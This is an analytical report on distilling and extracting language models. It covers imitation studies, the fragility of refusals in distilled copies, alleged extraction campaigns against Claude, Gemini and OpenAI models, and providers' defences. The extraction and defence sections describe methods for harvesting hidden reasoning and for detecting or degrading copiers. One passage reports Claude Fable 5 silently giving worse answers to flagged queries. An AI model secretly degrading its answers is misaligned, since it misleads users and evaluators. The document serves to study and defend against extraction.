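Copying everything an assistant does is much harder. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT. The training data was up to 150 million tokens of conversations and answers that people had shared publicly. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

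However, learning from the broad collection of conversations did not improve the models' scores on any benchmark tried. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. One copy's answer about machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong, which raters without expert knowledge could easily miss.

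To measure the copying of style, Gudibande and colleagues compared the copies' outputs with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. They also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which shows roughly how high a perfect copy could score:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | Copy after 20 million tokens | Copy after 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
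| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation of length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The copies learned an authoritative tone from the smallest amount of data but needed much more to learn when to write a list. This is probably because one tone suits most answers, while the right layout depends on the question.

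Narrower training also improved factual answers. After training on about 6,000 synthetic questions resembling those in the test, the larger model scored 27, which closed about two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues think pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. On this view, training a weak model on a strong model's facts may teach it to guess confidently when it lacks the answer.

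"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) found that a larger starting model improved the copies far more than additional ChatGPT data did. Copiers can now start from open-weight models far more capable than the first LLaMA. A copy made this way might do well on many of the target's tasks, but mainly because of abilities its starting model already had.

### Students trained on reasoning

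Newer experiments often train students on a teacher's reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that it writes before its final answer. These traces contain much more information about how the teacher approaches a problem than a finished answer does. A student can pick up their style almost completely. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 of Kimi K3's traces about chemical reactions and counted how often each model backtracked, or stopped to reconsider an earlier step:

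| Source | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracks per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's traces | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 12.6% | 0.27 |

However, the student may not have learned Kimi K3's usual way of reasoning. The researchers had shown Kimi K3 the correct product of each reaction and asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings. Either step could explain why Kimi K3 rarely backtracked. A copier's prompts can shape the answers she collects in the same way, and her copy will learn from those answers.

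A copy can match the original's wording without matching its reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the traces of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model to test whether the student would come to treat the same sentences as important. The study gave both models 128 traces and ranked each sentence by the attention it received. The two models' rankings were more alike after training than before. This suggests that the student learned something about the structure of the traces as well as their wording, though attention is only an indirect sign of how a model reaches its answer.

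Students don't always follow their teachers' procedures when they use tools. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on records of Claude repairing software. The student used all of the teacher's types of action, but its successful attempts shared only 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help students succeed, but a difference of about one percentage point is very weak evidence for that. The student also relied more heavily than the teacher on a few actions. The entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower, which is equivalent to having about a quarter fewer equally likely actions to choose from.

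*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that small differences add up over a long trace. A student with a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token as its teacher at each step would exactly reproduce a 4,000-token trace less than 2% of the time. It could still reach the right answer, because most problems have more than one valid solution.

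*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a language model can perform well without closely matching its teacher. The researchers tested Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks. Distillation improved performance in mathematics by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen student, but by only 0.2% for the 7-billion-weight student. The students' performance in mathematics did not correlate statistically significantly with how often their answers matched the teacher's. Good students didn't necessarily repeat the teacher's steps either, but the researchers measured this by word overlap, so the same argument in different words would count as different.

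In their study, when students were trained to follow instructions, the two methods that used the teacher's probabilities produced clear gains, but training on the teacher's text alone, which is all some people can access, produced no detectable gain on average.

These results fit the 2023 findings better than one might expect. The student still picks up its teacher's style easily, now including its style of reasoning. Better accuracy still doesn't show that the student works like its teacher.

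### The copy with a 97.6% match

In an apparent exception, *Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy reproduced 97.6% of its target's "hidden-state geometry", the directions of its hidden vectors. The copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 7.31% higher than the target's. The paper describes its method as a way to copy a production-grade language model.

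The target was distilGPT-2, a model with 81 million weights in six layers. Llama-3.3-70B, the target in the laboratory comparison of six extraction methods described earlier, has more than 800 times as many weights. The attack also required unrounded logits, and more of them per query than the width of the model's hidden vector. DistilGPT-2 has a width of 768, so the copier would need at least 769 logits per query. The commercial APIs that return log-probabilities give far fewer per token.

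Gharami and colleagues used those logits to recover an approximation of the model's last layer, using Carlini and colleagues' method. They kept this layer fixed in the copy and trained the layers below it to match the target's probabilities. No one could get this layer by asking a chatbot about itself.

The copy's perplexity was only 7% higher than the target's (1,959 against 1,826), but this is not much of an achievement because the target predicted so badly. A perplexity of 1,826 means that the target typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.05%. Even small language models normally have perplexities in the tens on ordinary text, so there was probably something wrong with the evaluation.

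The 97.6% figure is also hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a baseline, such as an untrained copy with the same fixed layer. The figure is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the hidden vectors of GPT-2-style models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. Copies with four to eight layers all scored between 97.3% and 97.65%, so the number of layers hardly mattered. The experiment may show that exposed logits are useful to a copier, but it doesn't show that someone could make a 97.6% copy of a large commercial model.

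### Do refusals carry over?

An assistant's safety training affects which requests it refuses and how it discusses sensitive subjects. Researchers often don't test whether a student acquires this behaviour. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations usually focus on whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities.

How close a copy comes depends heavily on its training data. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models' text became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Liang and colleagues trained Llama on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to prompts from collections designed for safety training. On one of these collections, Llama's toxicity score fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 3.55 with LoRD. In both studies, the training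 data covered the kind of behaviour the researchers measured.

Training a model on harmless requests can make it comply with harmful ones more often. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small assistants that already refused most harmful requests on about 15,000 ordinary instructions each. The teacher was a larger model from the same family as the student. After training, the students complied with harmful requests more often on most of the tests. For a Llama student on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the rate rose from 12% to between 30% and 40%, depending on how the researchers formatted the training text.

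On one test, a Gemma student lost about as many of its refusals when it learned from the dataset's own answers as when it learned from a teacher. So the loss here is partly due to further training, which damages the refusals a starting model already has. Budathoki and colleagues also used the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider may not be able to get.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports that a medical model's copy, trained only on harmless exchanges, was less safe than both the original and the model the copy started from.

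A student's starting model can also affect how safe the student is after safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied students that learned from a teacher to reason about safety before answering. They remained less safe than their teachers, and a more capable teacher didn't always produce a proportionally safer student. The paper traces some of the students' unsafe answers to habits of their starting models.

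*DART* (2026) suggests that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task but may lose the unstated limits on a model's behavior. Its student model learned to judge when demographic differences were relevant to a question, but not the constraints that kept its teacher's answers safe. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the other results. If the training examples never require the teacher to refuse, the student has little opportunity to learn when the teacher would.

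Rates of harmful answers are also a poor measure of fidelity, because two models that each refuse 10% of a set of requests might refuse entirely different ones. Testing whether a stand-in has copied the target's limits would require comparing the two models' decisions on each request, especially in borderline cases.

### What a copy made from self-descriptions would get right

Without a published test of such a copy, the following expectations are inferences from the experiments on training and self-description:

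| Feature of the target | Likely result in the copy |
|---|---|
| Name and maker | Matches what the target claims, even if the claim is false |
| Tone | Close when the copy talks about itself, less certain elsewhere |
| Stated rules | Often correct in clear cases that the starting model can recognise |
| Borderline refusals | Mostly those of the starting model |
| Skills and factual knowledge | Almost entirely those of the starting model |
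| Mistakes | Shared mainly where the two models already made the same ones |

The copy's tone is the hardest feature to predict. The copies of ChatGPT had learned an authoritative tone after training on 20 million tokens, while the self-description file in the earlier example had only 300,000. But Llama learned to output a plain translation from just 16 example translations, so a consistent habit, such as a cheerful greeting, might transfer from a small file. The self-description file would contain no examples of how the target lays out a recipe or comments code.

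The evidence on skills is stronger. The small Gemma model that Zhang, Li and Wang trained to pass as a larger one gained almost nothing on a broad exam. If training on self-descriptions leaves a copy's ordinary answers unchanged, the copy will match the target on ordinary tasks no better than it did before training. For example, if the target gets 90% of a test right and the starting model gets 70%, the copy can agree with the target on at most 80% of the questions.

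People tend to start by asking a chatbot who it is and what it can do, and such a copy was trained on these questions. To judge it fairly, raters would need questions whose answers they could check, including some that the original model gets wrong.

### The missing experiment

The experiment that would test these expectations should use an open-weight model as the target, so that researchers can read its probabilities and compare every copy with them. The copies would learn only from text, as an outsider's would. For each starting model, the researchers would compare six conditions:

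| Material given to the stand-in | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Measures how much it already resembles the target |
| The target's self-description, as a system prompt | Tests the cheapest method |
| The target's answers about itself, as training data | Tests whether training on them adds anything |
| Another assistant's answers about itself, with the target's name put in | Tests whether the content is specific to the target |
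| The target's answers to ordinary tasks | Provides the usual extraction method for comparison |
| Half self-descriptions and half ordinary tasks | Tests whether self-descriptions are worth part of the budget |

Each training condition should have the same number of queries, for example 1,000 in one set of runs and 10,000 in another. Answers to ordinary tasks may be longer, so a task-trained copy might do better only because it had more text to learn from. To rule this out, researchers should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of tokens.

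The starting models should include the target's own base model, a smaller model from the same family and an unrelated model about as large as the smaller one. Four kinds of training data, three starting models and two query budgets, with three random seeds for each combination, would require 72 training runs. The comparison with equal numbers of tokens would add more. Most of these runs would be short by current standards.

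None of the test prompts should appear in the training data, even in paraphrase. The researchers would need separate test sets for questions about the model itself, ordinary tasks, borderline requests and questions that the target answers wrongly. On the last set, only the same wrong answer as the target's would count as a match. With 2,000 prompts in a set and agreement of around 60%, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, small enough to detect a gain of five points.

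To make the results comparable, the researchers could calculate how much of the possible improvement each copy achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{F_{\text{copy}} - F_{\text{start}}}{F_{\text{repeat}} - F_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $F_{\text{start}}$ is the untrained starting model's agreement with the target, and $F_{\text{repeat}}$ is the target's agreement with a second set of its own answers. If agreement with the target is 60% for the starting model, 65% for the copy and 85% for the target itself, the copy has closed a fifth of the gap. The researchers should also report the KL divergence, because a model that always gives the most common answer can score higher on agreement than a perfect copy.

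The condition that uses another assistant's self-descriptions is especially important. If those descriptions worked as well as the target's own on every set of prompts, the target's account of itself would have contributed nothing beyond the target's name. If the target's own answers worked better on ordinary tasks, but only when the stand-in started from the target's base model, subliminal learning would be the most likely explanation.

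## What do real extraction campaigns collect, and how do providers respond?

If the accusations American AI companies made in 2026 are right, their rivals wanted the models' skills and had little interest in what the models said about themselves. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic listed what each developer was after, and none of the lists includes Claude's name, size or habits.

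### The accusations

| Accused | Alleged exchanges | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, using and coordinating tools |

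Claude's grades are useful for reinforcement learning. A developer can have its own model write ten solutions to a problem, then use the grades to decide which ones training should make more likely. Anthropic adds that some copiers want problems rather than answers, since reinforcement learning can require tens of thousands of different tasks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google didn't say who was responsible, but it attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It had not seen government-backed hackers attack frontier models directly.

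On 12 February 2026, the same day as Google's report, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI also claimed that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting reasoning and now combined synthetic data, large-scale cleaning of that data and training on preferences between answers.

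The largest alleged campaign came later in the year. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million conversations, nearly twice the February total, through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt, dating back to early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

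All of these accusations come from the accused companies' competitors. Anthropic says it identified the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence from network addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It published a summary of this evidence but not the records, so outsiders can't check the evidence. Its February post includes no reply from the three companies. In October, Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

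The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. Techzine makes this point about the Alibaba campaign, and it also applies to Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Testing that claim would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them.

### What self-description would add

Someone could ask Claude 2,000 questions about itself for a tiny fraction of the cost of these campaigns. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million across 24,000 accounts), so three accounts would be enough. One of the companies may have done this, and Anthropic may not have thought it worth mentioning. But nearly all the alleged effort went into collecting examples of useful work, and a company that can afford millions of queries presumably knows what helps its model.

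A developer using an API also has little reason to ask which model is responding, because the software normally specifies a model in each request. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of its release during the campaign. A public announcement would have been enough to prompt the change.

Copying the target's identity can even be a nuisance for a company selling its own assistant. Kimi repeatedly called itself Claude, which raised suspicions about its training data. DeepSeek was allegedly interested in politically acceptable answers, which also suggests that it wanted its model to behave differently from Claude in some ways. These developers would care much more about task accuracy than fidelity to the target.

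Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is the closest thing to self-description in the accusations. This reasoning doesn't have to match how Claude reached the answer, because a student model can learn to solve equations from a clear explanation either way.

This technique produces an explanation of a task, whereas "I reason carefully" describes only the model. A well-funded copier would probably get almost nothing from more such self-descriptions. Someone with a small budget who wants to imitate a personality might value them more.

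### Withholding the reasoning

Providers' main defence is to hide the model's full reasoning from customers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes several large developers. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the extraction of reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

Google gives users a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer check, in which the API returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created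 since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse among new accounts.

OpenAI has similar restrictions and tested its defences as a whole in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

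One way to interpret these rates is by the average cost of a success. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, the average cost is

$$\frac{c}{s}$$

At an assumed one cent per attempt, recovering the reasoning behind an earlier answer would have cost about two cents before the change and $5 after it. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, using six AI models as attackers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. The rates might differ for people with months to work on the problem. The new safeguards also include refusal training, filters and limits on reusing reasoning, so the overall figures don't show how much each one contributed.

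OpenAI also tested whether hiding a model's reasoning makes copies of it weaker. It trained students from the same starting model, either on what customers normally see (answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use) or with access to the teacher's exact reasoning. Students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests after fine-tuning, and the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets after further reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the exact reasoning is valuable to copiers. But they can still train on what customers see, and providers can't withhold the answers without withholding the service.

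The restrictions also affect legitimate developers. Programs that shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier messages, or that add reminders partway through, may fail Anthropic's check. Anthropic offers replacements for both, along with a setting that removes the affected reasoning instead of returning an error. It warns that this setting can significantly increase the number of tokens a customer pays for.

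O'Shei (2026), a developer, raises a more serious objection in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when a model works unsupervised. Reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If an agent that should tidy a database plans to delete a table, someone who can read the plan could stop it, but someone who sees only its actions may find out after the table is gone. A summary might include the plan, but the customer would have to trust that it did.

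### Detecting coordinated requests

Anthropic's example of an extraction query is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with complete reasoning. Many businesses might write a similar prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Providers therefore compare requests across accounts and share signs of extraction with one another.

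In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its methods had reduced the data collected by distillers, measured in extracted reasoning tokens, by about 90% to 99%. Distillers would therefore still get between 10 million and 100 million of every billion tokens they previously extracted.

The figure is self-reported and combines the effects of several defences, including the restrictions on reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that it has not been independently audited. The figure covers only Anthropic's platform, so it can't show whether the copiers gave up or switched to another provider. It may also miss extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise.

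Anthropic gives a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% for its filters. How many innocent users this affects depends on how common extraction is. Suppose that the rate is exactly 0.1% of legitimate requests, and that the filters catch 95% of extraction attempts:

| Extraction attempts per million requests | Attempts blocked | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
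| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |

A mistaken block can also cost the customer money. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, according to KultureGeek. The aim is to make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic says it has also turned down revenue from trillions of tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million.

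Account bans have become routine. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which slows access for honest users in those groups.

### Marking and altering answers

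A provider can also try to make copying detectable afterwards, for example by adding a statistical mark, or watermark, to the model's choice of words. Before each token, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and slightly raises the logits of one half. If the two halves were equally likely at first, adding 0.5 to the favoured logits would raise that half's probability from 50% to 62%. Readers wouldn't notice, but anyone with the key could count the favoured tokens.

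A student trained on enough marked text may pick up a weak version of the same preference. Let $g$ be the share of favoured tokens in $n$ tokens of the student's writing. If an unmarked model would choose them half the time, and the choices are independent, the strength of the evidence is

$$z = \frac{g - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

With a share of 51%, $z$ is 2 after 10,000 tokens, which could easily be chance if an investigator tests many models. After 100,000 tokens it is 6.3, which is extremely unlikely to be chance.

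A mark like this would be better evidence than a model calling itself Claude, since news articles written by people wouldn't follow a secret key. It still wouldn't show whether the developer got the text from the provider's API or from the web. The mark also affects every customer's answers, though usually slightly. Neither Anthropic's February list of defences nor Google's report mentions marking.

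Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Google says that its defences "can degrade student model performance", but gives no figure. Such methods are hard to assess because they become less effective if the provider explains exactly how it alters answers.

Claude Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to queries flagged as possible distillation. AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026) reports that researchers and competitors objected in June 2026 because this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic apologised and said it would instead send flagged queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

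The objection was strong. Suppose a model answers 90% of a test correctly, but the system silently degrades a tenth of its answers, so that only half of those are right. An evaluator would measure 86% and couldn't tell that the model was better than that. Telling the user about the switch lets an evaluator exclude the affected answers. It also lets a copier identify which answers came from the weaker model, but she still doesn't get the stronger model's answers to those questions.

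### Should a model say less about itself?

Training a model to refuse questions about its name, maker and size would give a provider very little protection. Customers who use a named API already know the model's name, and pretraining rarely teaches a closed model its own size. The campaigns described above sought reasoning and skills, which the model would still provide. Refusing wouldn't prevent fingerprinting either, since LLMmap also works with everyday tasks and a distinctive refusal can itself identify the model.

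A provider has the strongest reason not to name its underlying model when that model is open-weight, since a copier who identifies the family could start from the same weights. A company may also have a commercial reason to keep its supplier confidential. But it is uncertain how much starting from the same weights would help, and a determined copier could still try to identify the model by fingerprinting.

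Users have more to lose when a service doesn't disclose which model it runs. A hospital that approves a model for summarising notes needs to know when the service replaces that model. Researchers need the version to repeat an experiment, and auditors need it to recognise services that sell one model under another's name. For example, Google found that Xanthorox, a tool sold to hackers as an independent model, actually ran on commercial APIs and open-source software.

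A chatbot's own answer about which model it is can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive, so the provider's records are a better source. A service could show the model's name and version in its settings and in each API response, and notify customers when they change. The chatbot could then direct people to that information instead of guessing. Sharing these details would not give a copier more examples of the model's work.

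The European Union's AI Act requires different disclosures to users and regulators. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including the number of parameters, and to give information to companies that build on the model. Neither article requires a chatbot to tell its user which model it runs on.

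Whether to show the reasoning is a harder choice, because it is useful both to copiers and to people supervising an agent. A provider could give trusted auditors access to it under contract and show other customers a summary. That would help with investigations but wouldn't satisfy O'Shei, who is worried about the developer who has to stop an agent while it is running.

### Are the accusers entitled to object?

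Critics point out that distillation is an ordinary technique. Techzine traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his colleagues found that a small classifier could learn from a larger one's labels. Hugging Face's DistilBERT, released in 2019, was 40% smaller than Google's BERT and kept 97% of its performance. In October 2024, OpenAI itself encouraged developers to distill its models through its API and gave them instructions.

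Anthropic acknowledges that distillation can be legitimate but objects to companies doing it without permission. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, its terms prohibit this kind of training, and it says the accused companies used fraudulent accounts. If so, they broke the terms of service. Google goes further and calls extraction a form of intellectual property theft, which is a different wrong from breaking a contract.

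Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the same developers of training their models on others' work without permission. An author whose books went into a model without her consent may reasonably wonder why the model's answers deserve more protection than her books did. The companies' earlier treatment of authors doesn't excuse using false accounts, which is a separate wrong, but it does weaken their argument that nobody should train on material without its owner's consent.

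The providers' safety argument is separate from the question of ownership. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The earlier experiments on refusals partly support this, but the outcome varied with the training data. Whether a copy is dangerous therefore depends a lot on what its developer does after collecting the answers. The same warning would apply to an equally capable model built without copying and released without safeguards.

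Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it says would limit both ordinary training and large-scale distillation. It has a commercial interest in that policy as well as a security argument for it. Governments have also joined the dispute. KultureGeek reports that the United States accused Kimi K3 of plundering the capabilities of an Anthropic model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.
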